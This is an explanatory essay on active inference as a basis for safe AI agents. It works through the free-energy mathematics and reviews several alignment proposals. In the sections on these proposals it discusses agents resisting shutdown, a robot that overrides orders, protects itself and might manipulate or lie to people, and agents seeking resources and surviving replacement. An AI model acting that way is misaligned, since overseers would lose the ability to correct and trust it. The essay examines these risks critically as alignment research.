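# Active inference as a route to aligned AI agents

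## What is active inference, and how does such an agent decide what to do?

Active inference is a theory of how an agent perceives, plans and acts. The neuroscientist Karl Friston developed it with many collaborators as an account of the brain. *Active Inference*, the field's 2022 textbook by Parr, Pezzulo and Friston, treats all three as probabilistic inference, so the agent uses one kind of calculation to work out what is probably going on around it and what to do next. Its goals are a probability distribution over what it expects to observe, rather than a reward, and it acts to make those expectations come true.

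Engineers have since used the theory to design artificial agents. Some researchers also propose it as a route to AI alignment, the problem of building AI systems that pursue what people intend them to pursue. The Alignment Forum, a discussion site for that problem, has an entry listing the advantages that advocates of active inference see, including a principled balance between exploring and exploiting, and explicit beliefs that a human can interpret. Active inference competes with reinforcement learning, in which developers train an agent to maximise its total numerical reward. How useful these features are depends on how the agents work, especially how they acquire their goals.

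### The principle and the recipe

Writers on the subject often switch between the terms "free energy principle" and "active inference" without saying so. The free energy principle holds that any system that keeps itself distinct from its surroundings can be described mathematically as if it were minimising surprise. Surprise here means the negative logarithm of an observation's probability under a model, −ln p(o), rather than the feeling. An observation with a probability of 50% has a surprise of 0.69 nats (the unit for natural logarithms), and one with a probability of 1% has a surprise of 4.6. The usual example is a fish out of water. Being a fish means occupying some states often, such as being in water, and others rarely, such as being out of it. The rare states are the surprising ones, which is why *Free Energy, Value, and Attractors* can assert that surprise "defines the agent".

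Da Costa, Parr and colleagues (2020) set out the two assumptions the argument needs in *Active inference on discrete state-spaces*. The system must persist, meaning that it returns to a characteristic range of states after a disturbance. It must also have a boundary, a set of variables through which its inside and outside interact, such as the skin of a human body. If both assumptions hold, an observer can interpret the inside of the system as holding probabilistic beliefs about the outside. According to *Applications of the Free Energy Principle to Machine Learning and Neuroscience* (2021), this claim covers self-organising systems of any type and on any scale.

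The free energy principle is too broad to reveal much about any one system, and its proponents accept this. In *The free energy principle made simpler but not too simple*, Friston, Da Costa and colleagues (2022) call it "(almost) tautological" and grant that, as a mathematical statement, it cannot be falsified. They compare it to the principle of least action in physics, which a physicist can use to simulate the flight of a particular ball but not to learn how to throw one. Similarly, researchers can use the free energy principle to make predictions about a given person or machine only after they specify a model of it, and an experiment can then refute that model.

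Active inference takes the description and uses it as a set of instructions. *A free energy principle for a particular physics* (2019) marks the step. Self-organising things, on its account, "will appear to minimise expected free energy", which is a statement about how they look from outside. An engineer can instead define the quantity first and then build something that minimises it. *A Factor Graph Description of Deep Temporal Active Inference* reduces the building to two procedures. Somebody specifies a probabilistic model of the agent's observations, and the agent then processes everything it senses by minimising free energy under that model. In an organism the model starts with the DNA. In an artificial agent a scientist or engineer writes it. (Whether the principle alone, with no such model, implies any goals is a separate dispute.)

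According to *Resilience and active inference*, the term "active inference" usually has a narrower meaning in applied modelling, where it refers to a family of programs that treat the world as a partially observable Markov decision process. This is a standard mathematical model of a world that moves in steps from one state to the next, where the agent cannot see the state and has to infer it from observations. Tutorials and software packages use this version, and it is the easiest one for seeing how an agent makes a decision.

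### From the brain to artificial agents

Pezzulo, Parr and Friston (2024), in *Active inference as a theory of sentient behavior*, trace the ideas behind active inference back to Hermann von Helmholtz, who argued in the 1860s that perception is an unconscious inference from sensations to their causes. A second source is cybernetics, the study of control systems that took shape in the 1940s. Cyberneticists described goal-directed action as a loop in which a system compares the actual reading with a desired one and acts to shrink the gap. Around 2000, neuroscientists developed Helmholtz's idea into predictive coding, a theory in which the brain constantly predicts its own sensory input and passes only the errors up to higher levels of processing.

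In active inference, perception and action both reduce the mismatch between what an agent predicts and what it senses. The agent can revise its beliefs, or it can change the world so that its next sensation fits the prediction. Jan Kulveit, who leads a research group on systems composed of humans and AIs, used a cup of tea to illustrate this in the 2024 podcast interview *Understanding Agency with Jan Kulveit*. Suppose his brain predicts that he will be holding the cup in a few seconds. He is not holding it, so there is an error, which he can remove by correcting the prediction or by picking up the cup. Kulveit added that neuroscientists now find the predictive account of perception fairly uncontroversial but still disagree about extending it to action.

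*A Minimal Active Inference Agent* (2015) says that active inference "blurs the distinction between a prediction and an intention". The English word "will" is similarly ambiguous, since "I will be home by six" can be a forecast or a promise.

An active inference agent can hold its goal as an expectation about what will happen to it. *Reinforcement Learning or Active Inference?* (Friston, Daunizeau and Kiebel, 2009) gave an early demonstration using the mountain-car problem, a standard exercise in which a car has to park high on a hill that its engine is too weak to climb directly. The car must first back up the opposite slope to gain momentum. Reinforcement learning handles this by rewarding arrival, but the researchers used no reward. They chose a desired distribution over positions and velocities, concentrated on the parking spot, and then adjusted the forces in a training world until a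 car left to itself would end up there. The agent went through 16 trials in that world without acting, and so learned to expect to arrive. When the researchers moved it to the ordinary landscape and let it act, it backed up, gathered speed and climbed the hill, even when a simulated wind pushed it about.

The paper presents this as evidence that adaptive behaviour needs no notion of reward, value or utility. The agent's equations do not contain any of these. But the researchers chose the destination, and the agent learned to expect to reach it by training in an environment that reflected their choice.

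The mountain car reacted from moment to moment. Later models work in discrete steps and plan by comparing whole sequences of actions, which the field calls policies. (In reinforcement learning, a policy is instead a rule that maps situations to actions.) In *Active inference and learning*, choosing a policy, estimating the current state and learning all minimise the same quantity, and simulated animals forage in a maze this way. Machine-learning researchers then took an interest, and *The Free Energy Principle for Perception and Action* (2022) reviews the theory from a deep learning perspective. *Inferential planning in the frontal cortex*, a neuroscience paper from August 2026, still has the same core idea of an agent that acts both to bring about outcomes and to reduce uncertainty.

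### The generative model

The agent bases everything it does on its generative model, a probabilistic model of how hidden states change, how they respond to actions, and how they produce observations. The states are called hidden only because the agent has to infer them.

Suppose a delivery robot is low on battery. It knows of one wall socket, which gives power 80% of the time. It also knows that the building's new charging dock is equally likely to be in the east or west wing, and that a sign in the lobby shows which. The robot has one move to plan, and it can either plug in at the socket or read the sign.

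The usual model has four parts, each a table of probabilities with a letter for a name. The definitions are those of *Simulating Emotions*, a 2019 modelling paper, applied here to the robot:

- A links states to observations. At the socket, the robot observes power with probability 0.8 and no power with probability 0.2, wherever the dock is. At the sign, it reads "east" for certain if the dock is in the east wing and "west" for certain if it is in the west wing.
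- B gives the effects of actions. If the robot chooses the socket, it ends up at the socket. Nothing it does moves the dock.
- C holds the preferences, a probability for each thing the robot might observe: power, no power, "east", "west".
- D holds the starting beliefs. The robot knows where it is, and gives each wing a probability of one half.

Some versions add a fifth table, E, which represents habits by raising the probability of policies the agent often follows. *Active inference from scratch*, Heins's tutorial for the software package pymdp, teaches beginners to write A, B, C and D as arrays of numbers.

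A, B and D multiply together into a single joint probability for any history of states and observations. For two time steps, with s for states, o for observations and a for the action between them, it is:

p(o₁, o₂, s₁, s₂ | a₁) = p(s₁) × p(s₂ | s₁, a₁) × p(o₁ | s₁) × p(o₂ | s₂)

The first factor on the right comes from D, the second from B and the last two from A. C does not appear.

Accounts of the theory differ on whether C, the preference distribution, is part of the generative model. Van Oostrum, Langer and Ay (2024), in *A Concise Mathematical Description of Active Inference in Discrete Time*, keep the two separate and treat C as something "we assume is given to the agent". Da Costa and colleagues build preferences into the model as an "optimism bias", so that the model rates preferred sensations as more likely and a preference becomes a belief about what the agent is likely to work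 towards. *Toward AI That Understands Self and Others* (2026), which applies the framework to alignment, goes further and uses one letter, p, for both the model that explains observations and the standard that scores plans, so a reader cannot tell from the formulas which part of p describes the world and which part describes what the agent is to bring about. Keeping C separate lets anyone inspecting the agent see which preferences its designer put in.

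The difference also appears in learning. An agent can start with poor versions of A, B and D and improve them from experience, but the learning rules that van Oostrum and colleagues describe include none for C. Their method is close to counting. Suppose the robot's belief about the socket rests on 8 remembered successes and 2 failures, which gives 0.8. One more failure lowers the estimate to about 0.73. If the robot is unsure which state it was in when it made an observation, it divides the count among the candidate states in proportion to its beliefs. Da Costa and colleagues explicitly describe the same arrangement in living things. On their account, living things are born with fundamental preferences that experience cannot update, such as a body temperature of around 37 °C, and the rest of the model adapts around them.

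### Perception: variational free energy

Suppose an observation comes in. The correct response is to apply Bayes' rule, the formula for updating probabilities on evidence, and compute how probable each hidden state now is. In a model of any size this takes too much computation, because the agent would have to add up the probability of the observation over every possible combination of hidden causes. So it takes an adjustable distribution q(s), its current belief about the states, and tunes it until a computable score is as low as possible. ("Belief" in this literature always means a probability distribution, with no suggestion that the agent is conscious of anything.) The score is the variational free energy:

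F = KL[q(s) ‖ p(s)] − E[ln p(o | s)]

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another, which is zero when they match and positive otherwise. E is an average under the belief q. The first term, complexity, measures how far the agent has moved from what it believed beforehand. The second, accuracy, measures how well the new belief accounts for what the agent has just observed. An agent that minimises F explains the observation well while changing its beliefs no more than the evidence warrants.

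Suppose the lobby sign is smudged, so the robot reads it correctly only 95% of the time, and the robot reads "east". If it ignores the reading and stays at 50/50, complexity is zero but the belief explains the reading badly, and F is 1.52. If it becomes certain that the dock is in the east wing, the belief explains the reading about as well as any belief can, but it has moved further from 50/50 than a smudged sign justifies, and F is 0.74. F is lowest, at 0.69, when the belief is 95% east and 5% west, which is exactly the answer Bayes' rule gives.

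That minimum of 0.69 is also the surprise of the observation, −ln 0.5, since the robot had given "east" a probability of one half before it looked. This is no accident. One can rearrange the same quantity as

F = KL[q(s) ‖ p(s | o)] − ln p(o)

where p(s | o) is the exact Bayesian answer. A divergence is never negative, so F can never fall below the surprise. It touches it when the belief is exactly right. In practice agents often restrict q to simple forms, for instance by treating each time step separately, and then they get as close as the restriction allows.

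Pezzulo and colleagues use this second form to explain the different roles of perception and action. Perception reduces the divergence by changing q, while action can reduce the surprise by changing the data, o.

### Planning: expected free energy

Variational free energy scores beliefs about observations the agent already has. Plans concern future observations, so the agent scores each policy by its expected free energy, G, which averages over the observations the agent predicts under that policy. Researchers dispute whether G follows from the free energy principle or is an extra assumption.

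The formula comes in two common forms. With π for a policy and C(o) for the probability that the preference table gives to an observation, the first is

G(π) = KL[q(o | π) ‖ C(o)] + E[H[p(o | s)]]

The divergence on the left is risk, which measures how far the observations the agent predicts under the policy differ from those it prefers. The right-hand term is ambiguity, the uncertainty about observations that would remain even if the agent knew the true state. H is entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is. A flaky socket and a dark room are both ambiguous in this sense. Da Costa and colleagues give switching on a light as an example of an action that lowers ambiguity.

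The second form is

G(π) = −(information gain) − E[ln C(o)]

Information gain is the divergence between the agent's beliefs about the states with and without the new observation, KL[q(s | o, π) ‖ q(s | π)], averaged over the observations it predicts. The last term is the expected log preference. Because both terms are subtracted and lower scores are better, the agent favours policies that teach it something or lead to preferred observations.

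Van Oostrum and colleagues prove that the two forms are equal. Risk is the sum of −H[q(o | π)] and −E[ln C(o)]. Adding ambiguity to the first term gives the negative of the information gain, which is the agent's total uncertainty about what it will observe minus the uncertainty that would remain if it knew the state. This difference measures how much the observation can reveal about the state. The other term, −E[ln C(o)], is the negative of the expected log preference. An agent that avoids risk and ambiguity is therefore also seeking information and preferred outcomes.

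In the second form, if C is flat, meaning the agent prefers every observation equally, the preference term is the same for all policies and the agent only explores. If no policy would teach the agent anything, it maximises expected log preference, which is the expected utility of economics with ln C as the utility.

Some designers write preferences over hidden states instead of observations, and risk then compares states. Agents that are still learning their tables usually get an additional term for what an action would teach them about A or B. Torresan, Kanai and Baltieri (2025) call this term novelty in *Prior preferences in active inference agents*. It rewards trying actions whose effects the agent does not yet know.

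### From scores to choices

The agent turns each policy's score into a probability with the softmax rule. It takes the exponential of minus each score, then divides each result by their total so that the probabilities add up to one.

P(π) = exp(−G(π)) / (sum of exp(−G) over all policies)

A policy with a lower score gets a higher probability, but the agent can still choose the others. Many versions multiply the score G by a precision parameter before taking the exponential. High precision gives the best policy nearly all the probability, while low precision makes the agent choose almost at random. *Normative active inference* (2025), which applies the framework to the governance of AI, follows the usual convention of calling these probabilities the agent's prior beliefs about policies. Under this convention, an agent chooses a plan by forming a belief about what it will do.

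The next step depends on the implementation. In van Oostrum and colleagues' version, the agent draws a policy at random according to these probabilities, performs its first action and discards the rest. In Da Costa and colleagues' version, the agent adds up the probabilities of all the policies that begin with the same action, then performs the action with the largest sum. In both versions, it then makes a new observation, updates its beliefs by minimising F, recomputes G and chooses again.

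The standard demonstration is a T-shaped maze. One arm holds a reward and the other a loss, the agent does not know which is which, and a cue elsewhere in the maze shows which arm holds the reward. Van Oostrum and colleagues calculate the choice for an agent that plans two moves ahead. The agent goes to the cue first with a probability of about 0.30, against 0.27 for each arm and 0.15 for staying in the centre. The margin is small partly because entering an arm also reveals where the reward is, though it risks a loss. If the agent visits the cue and learns that the reward is on the right, the information gain of every further move falls to zero and the right arm becomes the most probable choice. The order of looking first and acting second follows from the calculation, without a programmed rule.

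### The socket and the sign

The delivery robot's problem is small enough to solve by hand. The sign is clean again, so it settles the east-or-west question. The designer sets C to 0.5 for power, 0.2 for no power, and 0.15 for each of the two sign readings.

For the socket, the robot predicts power with probability 0.8 and no power with probability 0.2. Risk is 0.8 × ln(0.8/0.5) + 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.2), or 0.376. Ambiguity is the entropy of an 80/20 gamble, 0.500. The score is the sum of the two, about 0.88.

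For the sign, the robot predicts "east" and "west" with probability 0.5 each, while the preference table gives each reading 0.15. Risk is therefore ln(0.5/0.15), or 1.20. Ambiguity is zero because the dock's location determines the reading, so the score is also 1.20. Softmax then gives the socket a probability of 0.58.

The second form of G gives the same scores. The robot learns nothing about the dock from the socket, so the socket's information gain is zero and its whole score comes from the expected log preference. The sign resolves a 50/50 question, so its information gain is ln 2, or 0.69 nats, but its readings have low preferences, which worsen its score by 1.90.

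Now the designer changes the table and nothing else. Power gets 0.3, no power stays at 0.2, and each sign reading gets 0.25.

| Preferences in C | Option | Risk | Ambiguity | Information gain | Expected log preference | Score G | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power 0.5, no power 0.2, readings 0.15 each | Socket | 0.376 | 0.500 | 0 | −0.876 | 0.88 | 0.58 |
| | Sign | 1.204 | 0 | 0.693 | −1.897 | 1.20 | 0.42 |
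| Power 0.3, no power 0.2, readings 0.25 each | Socket | 0.785 | 0.500 | 0 | −1.285 | 1.29 | 0.36 |
| | Sign | 0.693 | 0 | 0.693 | −1.386 | 0.69 | 0.64 |

The robot now reads the sign with a probability of 0.64. The only change is in how much preference it gives up by going to look, which is set by the designer's table. Its model of the building and its uncertainty about the dock are the same as before, reading the sign would still give it 0.69 nats of information, and power is still the outcome it prefers most.

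If the designer instead gives each reading 0.01 and power 0.78, the robot looks at the sign about 3% of the time. If "no power" stays at 0.2, the two options are equally likely when each reading has about 0.185 and power about 0.43. Higher precision makes the robot more likely to choose whichever option the table favours. Multiplying the scores by four raises the socket's probability under the first table from 0.58 to 0.79, and the sign's under the second from 0.64 to 0.91.

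A designer can keep sign readings and electricity from competing for the same probability by giving each its own table. The T-maze model does this by treating the cue and the reward as separate kinds of observation, and it gives both cue readings the same preference. Suppose the robot has one table for power and a second, flat table for text on the sign. While the robot is at the sign it still has no power, so the first table now determines the penalty for looking, and every setting of that table affects the robot's curiosity. If the table gives power 0.7 and no power 0.3, the robot is almost exactly undecided about whether to read the sign. With 0.9 and 0.1, it reads the sign about a quarter of the time.

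The information term is built into the mathematics, but the agent always weighs it against preferences that someone chose. How much the agent explores therefore depends partly on those preferences, even though exploration can seem to follow from the mathematics alone.

Kulveit told Filan that the basic framework contains no drive towards anything useful. Without preferences, such a system would explore a little and then try to make its environment more predictable. Researchers supply the missing drive with "fixed priors", expectations such as a normal body temperature that evolution has set and experience never revises. A delivery robot inherits no such priors. Torresan and colleagues observe that somebody has to specify the preference distribution in advance, because active inference agents in general cannot learn what they should do, and that how to specify it has had "hardly any attention".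 With four possible observations, a designer can try a few numbers and check the consequences by hand, though even then the effect on the sign is easy to miss. An AI system working in a hospital or an office would face more possible observations than anyone could list, and it is unclear who would specify C for it.

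## Which active inference designs have been proposed for safe AI?

Five proposals for safe AI based on active inference are detailed enough to examine. They differ most in where the agent's preferences come from. In some, the agent infers them from people or receives them as written instructions. In others, a designer sets them as numbers, as in the delivery robot's table. Researchers have run two of the designs, both as small driving simulations. The other three have not been run.

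### What proponents claim

Between them, proponents give five reasons to expect such agents to be safer than agents trained on reward.

1. The agent's goals sit in a separate place where people can inspect them. Friston, Ramstead and colleagues (2022), in *Designing Ecosystems of Intelligence from First Principles*, argue that developers can query an explicit generative model and trace its inferences afterwards, whereas most current AI systems are black boxes.
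2. The agent represents its own uncertainty, which makes it cautious. Da Costa, Gavenčiak and colleagues (2024), in *Possible Principles for Aligned Structure Learning Agents*, give the example of an assistant that asks what a request means before acting on it.
3. The agent tries to match a distribution rather than maximise a number, which discourages extreme behaviour. Friston and colleagues call this "satisficing", or settling for what is good enough.
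4. The agent minimises surprise, so it accepts correction. This claim comes from Wen (2025), in *A Framework for Inherently Safer AGI through Language-Mediated Active Inference*.
5. Agents that share a model of the world will come to share goals. Friston and colleagues build their whole design on this idea.

Friston and colleagues treat a version of reinforcement learning as a special case of active inference, in which the agent has one very precise preference, for reward, and only vague ones about everything else. Most agents would have many preferences of different strengths. A person may prefer coffee in the morning but accept tea, and feel far more strongly about not being eaten. Such an agent looks for behaviour that satisfies all its preferences well enough, so it gains less by taking any one outcome to an extreme. Da Costa and colleagues add that the risk term steers the agent away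 from outcomes that have a low probability under its preference distribution. Both arguments depend on which preferences someone has put into that distribution.

Wen supports the claim about correction with little more than a sentence, and it is the weakest of the five as stated. If the agent's model includes its preferences and it expects to finish its task, it will find a shutdown surprising, so minimising surprise gives it a reason to resist.

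Inspecting the preference table helps only if the agent has no goals stored elsewhere. In *Properties of current AIs and some predictions of the evolution of AI* (2022), Leventov, who writes about active inference on AI safety forums, imagines agents built to store their beliefs explicitly, in an environment where success depends only on those beliefs. Secret beliefs would then use energy and bring no benefit, so the agents would not develop any. Since goals in active inference are beliefs about one's own preferences, the goals would be explicit too. Leventov adds that the agents might still collude unless the environment has a stable equilibrium, and he leaves open whether anyone can design such an environment. Hospitals and offices do not meet his condition, because success there depends mostly on results, whatever beliefs produced them.

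### A network of agents that share beliefs

*Designing Ecosystems of Intelligence* is a white paper by 20 researchers at the AI lab of the company VERSES. They expect advanced AI to emerge from a network of many agents, including people, rather than from one very large model.

One proposed design is a network of agents that share their beliefs, illustrated by the example of an elephant in a dark room. One person feeling around would touch a tail, then some legs, then a trunk, and eventually work out what is there. Six people who call out what they feel would get there faster, but only if they all have the concepts of a tail, a leg and a trunk and a common language for them. The network is meant to give machines the same advantage. Each agent's model is a graph made of small pieces of a probability distribution, and the agent updates its beliefs by passing messages between the pieces. Agents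 that hold copies of the same piece can also pass messages to each other. Each message has to carry a list of probabilities, a label for the piece it concerns and its sender's address. An agent listens to the messages from which it expects to gain the most information.

People are members of the network in this design, and the machines would learn to take the perspective of the people they deal with instead of being given a table of human values. Friston and colleagues call this ability sympathetic intelligence. They give no rule for what the network should do when its members' preferences conflict. They warn that those with power could abuse such a system, and they conclude that technical means alone cannot solve this problem and that regulation, social policy and ethical norms will probably have to help.

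The white paper reports no experiment on such a network. It ends with a roadmap of four stages and a time for each:

| Stage | What the agents can do | Proof of principle | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentient | Plan by seeking information and preferred outcomes | Established | 6 months |
| Sophisticated | Plan by asking what they will believe after acting | Established | 1 year |
| Sympathetic | Take the perspective of users and other agents | Provisional | 2 years |
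| Shared | Form a collective intelligence with people | Aspirational | 8 years |

"Sentient" here means only that the agent responds to its senses. Friston and colleagues equate the "sophisticated" stage with what people usually call artificial general intelligence. Even counting from the paper's January 2024 revision, the first three periods have ended, and VERSES has since stopped its AI work.

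### Inferring what people want

Da Costa and colleagues want agents to learn human preferences by inferring how people model the world. In active inference, a person's generative model includes their preferences, so an agent that infers the model also learns what the person wants. The agent would watch what someone observes and does, then look for the model that best explains it. Computational psychiatrists already do something similar when they select the model that best accounts for a patient's choices.

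The hard part is structure learning, which means working out what hidden variables exist and which cause which. The delivery robot never had to do this because its designer laid out the tables in advance. An agent can take a shortcut by assuming the other person's model is the same as its own, but this fails where the two models differ, as a teacher's and a learner's would.

The proposal needs a measure of how well a person is doing, and it takes one from the theory:

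well-being(t) = ln P(d) = −harm(t)

Here d is the data the person has at time t, and P is the person's own model, so harm is the same quantity as surprise.

Da Costa and colleagues say this definition is fairly well established in the active inference literature, but it gives odd results unless the person's model rates things as likely *because* the person wants them. Otherwise, an unexpected inheritance would count as a harm, and more pain would count as little harm to a patient who has learned to expect it. A commuter can expect a late train without wanting one, and an agent that infers only one distribution for the commuter cannot tell the expectation from the wish. The same difficulty arises when a designer uses one letter for both the world model and the preferences, but here the agent has to separate the two in another person.

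To show how the definition could be used, Da Costa and colleagues sketch a mathematical version of the Three Laws of Robotics, which Isaac Asimov invented for his science fiction. The First Law forbids a robot to injure a human being or, through inaction, to let one come to harm. With h for the person's harm and a for a course of action, the robot's score is:

G(a) = KL[p(h | a) ‖ C(h)] + E[−ln p(o | h)]

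This is the risk-plus-ambiguity form of expected free energy, with the risk term limited to one person's harm. The designer chooses C(h) so that low harm is much more probable than high harm, for example by making the probability fall exponentially as harm increases. The robot then tries to find out how the person is doing and to make their harm match the distribution C.

Because the robot tries to match the distribution C, it can prefer an action that might harm a person to one that certainly won't. Suppose there are only two levels, harmed and unharmed, C gives "unharmed" 95%, and ambiguity is the same for every action. An action that is certain to leave the person unharmed has a risk of ln(1/0.95), or about 0.05. An action with a 5% chance of harming them matches C exactly and has a risk of zero, so the robot slightly prefers it. A designer who knows about this problem can shrink the difference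 to 0.001 by raising 95% to 99.9%.

When several people could be harmed, the robot needs joint preferences over the harm to all of them. Da Costa and colleagues suggest using the same distribution for each person, independent of the others, and say the right choice is an ethical and societal question beyond their paper.

Da Costa and colleagues expect the robot to learn the other two laws from experience. It would learn to obey orders because disobedience surprises people and so harms them. It would learn to protect itself because it cannot prevent harm if it no longer exists. But the robot would do what it believed was best for people even if they ordered it not to. The researchers accept this, and say that designers should therefore limit what such agents can do until the agents have a superhuman understanding of what is good for people. They also accept that an agent could use its understanding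 of people to manipulate them, and that even a benevolent one might lie to them for their own good.

A robot that protects itself and overrides orders is hard to reconcile with the claim that active inference agents accept correction. The robot would treat an order to shut down like any other, and refuse it if it thought shutting down would lead to people being harmed.

Nobody has built this design. It requires agents that can represent other agents whose models differ from their own, a capability that "remains to be developed", according to the paper.

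### A model written in sentences

Wen, a researcher at IBM, writes that in complex environments the usual tables of numeric preferences are "no more transparent than neural network weights". The tables also take expert knowledge to design, and agents that use them are hard to scale to real-world tasks.

This concession weakens the claim that an agent's goals can be inspected, for every design that stores preferences as numbers. If thousands of these numbers interact, a person could read them all and still not know what the agent would do.

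Wen's solution is to have a large language model hold the four tables as sentences. The examples come from ARC, a set of puzzles in which the solver has to work out how one coloured grid turns into another:

- A, which links states to observations, might say that a pattern with diagonal symmetry should show matching elements across the diagonal.
- B, which gives the effects of actions, might say that "rotate" turns a pattern clockwise by 90 degrees.
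- C, the preferences, might say "Maintain solution parsimony with 95% confidence while satisfying all test cases."
- D, the starting beliefs, might say that most of the puzzles involve geometric transformations.

The agent also evaluates its plans in words. It ranks them first by how well they balance learning against preferred outcomes, then by how well they avoid risk and ambiguity, and repeats this until the two rankings agree. These criteria are the two forms of G, which are mathematically equal, so Wen treats agreement as a check on the reasoning. The check is weak because the same language model produces both rankings and can make the same mistake twice.

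The full system has many such agents in a hierarchy, with human values at the top. Each agent receives preferences from the level above and reports its prediction errors up to that level. Preferences sent with high precision act as firm commands, while those sent with low precision leave the lower agent room to respond to new evidence. Wen expects this structure to keep failures contained, since an error in a lower agent cannot spread without approval from above. Wen also expects it to keep every agent's preferences consistent with those of the people at the top.

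The system also changes itself by creating new agents. An agent creates more specialised ones if its memory outgrows its limits and it can no longer make decisive plans. If prediction errors persist, a high-level agent creates new agents with different preferences and starting beliefs. Wen would put "immutable safety constraints" into the first prompts, but does not explain what would keep them intact as agents rewrite each other's preferences. Wen also predicts that agents will develop strategies for gathering resources and preserving themselves, and advises researchers to watch for the survival strategies of obsolete agents that face replacement. Wen hopes people will notice dangerous strategies because the agents have to write them down.

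That would work only if the sentences governed the agent's behaviour. A sentence in C is easy to read, but a neural network interprets it and selects the agent's actions. Wen raises this problem when discussing Constitutional AI, a method that trains a language model against a written list of principles. Such a model may learn to produce safe-sounding answers that are unrelated to what it does. Wen argues that active inference offers stronger guarantees because of its mathematical basis. But the guarantees apply to an agent that actually minimises free energy, and a language model that reasons about free energy in words may not do that. Wen also lists as an open problem the assumption that natural language makes the system transparent.

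Wen writes that the paper "remains conceptual". It reports no results, but proposes experiments on ARC that would measure how agents respond to human feedback in the middle of a task, how far their preferences drift under pressure, and how human-like their reasoning looks.

### Gatekeepers on a simulated highway

Walters, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Free Energy Risk Metrics for Systemically Safe AI*, leave the agent unchanged and add a supervisor called a gatekeeper. The gatekeeper simulates what will happen if the agent carries on as it is, scores those futures against the preferences of the people in charge, and intervenes if the risk is too high. The agent never sees these preferences. Walters and colleagues hope this will help prevent reward hacking, in which an agent scores well without doing what its designers wanted.

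People put their values into the system by defining a loss L, a number that is higher for worse outcomes. The gatekeeper turns the loss into a preference distribution:

C(L) = exp(−βL) / Z

Z makes the probabilities add up to one, and β sets how strongly the distribution favours low losses. People can choose β by stating how many times more desirable the best outcome is than the worst. If they say 100 and the losses run from 0 to 1, β is ln 100, or about 4.6. The risk score sums free energy over the coming steps, with a discount for later ones.

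One version of the score, expected free energy, rewards information gain, so it favours exploring. The other penalises information gain, so it favours futures with few surprises. Walters and colleagues suggest that the second may suit safety-critical uses better. This counts against the claim that representing uncertainty makes an agent cautious, because an agent can treat uncertainty as a reason to explore or to hold back, depending on whether its designer chooses to reward or penalise information gain.

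The researchers tested gatekeepers on a simulated highway with 24 vehicles. Twelve were background traffic, and the other 12 were test cars with two driving styles: "Hotshot", which involves tailgating and aggressive lane changes, and "Defensive", which involves less of both. They put gatekeepers in either four or all 12 of the test cars and ran each arrangement 1,200 times, for up to 80 steps. Every five steps, each gatekeeper simulated 128 possible futures, ten steps ahead, and averaged its risk score with those of its neighbours. The risk threshold was 2, but to avoid rapid switching, a car changed to Defensive when the score rose above 2.2 and back to Hotshot when it fell below 1.8.

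In two comparison fleets, all 12 test cars stayed either Hotshot or Defensive. The Hotshot fleet had the best scores for speed but crashed far more. With gatekeepers in all 12 cars, the fleet had a lower loss than either, most clearly around step 25. It crashed about as rarely as the Defensive fleet for the first half of the run, but more often after that. With gatekeepers in only four cars, the fleet had slightly but measurably fewer crashes than the Hotshot fleet. Typically, between 10% and 40% of the test cars were driving defensively at any time.

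The results show that looking ahead and slowing down when necessary can beat a fixed driving style, but they provide little evidence about active inference. The gatekeepers could observe everything relevant in the simulation, so Walters and colleagues dropped the uncertainty terms. They state that this makes the risk score identical to discounted expected utility, so a designer could have written the same gatekeeper without using free energy. The experiment also could not test whether hiding the preferences prevents reward hacking, because the cars followed fixed rules and did not learn.

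The loss combined speed, collisions and distance from other cars. The researchers chose its constants and the threshold of 2 by judgement. They point out that anyone who wants fewer crashes can raise the penalty for a collision. The people in charge can see and change that number, which is an advantage, but they could do the same with a reward function.

### A car that weighs two traffic rules

The simulation in *Normative active inference* (2025) also concerns driving, but here the preferences belong to the agent itself. Constant, Albarracin and Friston wanted an agent that could handle conflicting legal rules. Their simulated car is in the left lane when an emergency vehicle may be approaching. The law requires the car to move over for an emergency vehicle but also prohibits crossing a solid line.

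The proposed solution makes preferences depend on context. The preference table C gets an extra dimension, with separate preferences for normal conditions and emergencies, and the car has to infer which applies. It initially assigns a 12.5% probability to an emergency. A siren sounds with a probability of 87.5% in an emergency and 12.5% otherwise. The car mildly prefers to reach the right lane in normal conditions, and this preference is much stronger in an emergency. In both contexts, it strongly prefers not to hear other drivers honk, and it expects honking if it crosses a solid line.

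The researchers ran seven conditions, with ten decisions in each:

| Line | Emergency | What the car did | Confidence in its choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | No | Kept its lane | Low |
| Full | Yes | Crossed, despite the honking | High when crossing |
| Dashed | No | Crossed | Low |
| Dashed | Yes | Crossed | Rising |
| Full, then dashed | No | Waited for the dashed line, then crossed | Low |
| Full, then dashed | Yes | Crossed the full line quickly, despite the honking | Rising |
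| Full, then dashed | Begins partway through | Crossed after a slightly longer wait | Rising |

The car behaved as a sensible driver would in all seven cases. The researchers interpret its low confidence in normal conditions as vigilance, because a car that is unsure of the context can still update its beliefs when it detects a siren. They suggest that self-driving cars could display their confidence as a coloured light on the roof, to help other drivers predict what the cars will do.

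The researchers put human values into the model through the table, which they filled in by hand to illustrate the method. The car crosses the full line in an emergency because they made its preference for the right lane strong enough to outweigh the honking. The simulation shows that context-dependent preferences can express a rule with an exception, but not that an agent could work out the exception itself. The researchers acknowledge that their model handles one specific task and does not learn from experience.

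Inspecting the table shows that the car has no preference about the full line, which its behaviour does not reveal. It stays in its lane only because it expects other drivers to honk, so it treats the law as a risk of being punished. If it learned that nobody honks at night, it would have no reason to obey the line then. The researchers suggest that such an agent could learn local norms by observing how often people do things, and mention that pedestrians in France tend to ignore red lights when there is no danger, while those in Germany may not. An agent that learned this way would pick up what people do, which can differ from what the law requires.

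### Do agents with the same model want the same things?

In *Goal alignment without alignment on epistemology, ethics, and science is futile* (2023), Leventov makes the most direct case that agents with a shared world model would also come to share goals, so nobody would need to write a preference table for each agent. He points out that an active inference agent chooses between plans, and that an apparent goal is only a predicted state within a plan, which the agent may drop at the next step. He therefore argues for aligning the generative model that produces the plans, which he divides into methodology (how to reason, including about ethics), science (how the world works) and facts (the current state of the world). If people and AI systems agreed on all three, they should arrive at the same predictions and plans, and goal alignment would "take care of itself".

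Conversely, he argues that anyone who asks an AI system to make people happy relies on it to have the right ideas about what happiness is, how to tell whether people are happy, and what it may do to them in the process. If its science or ethics differ from ours, agreeing on the word "happy" achieves very little.

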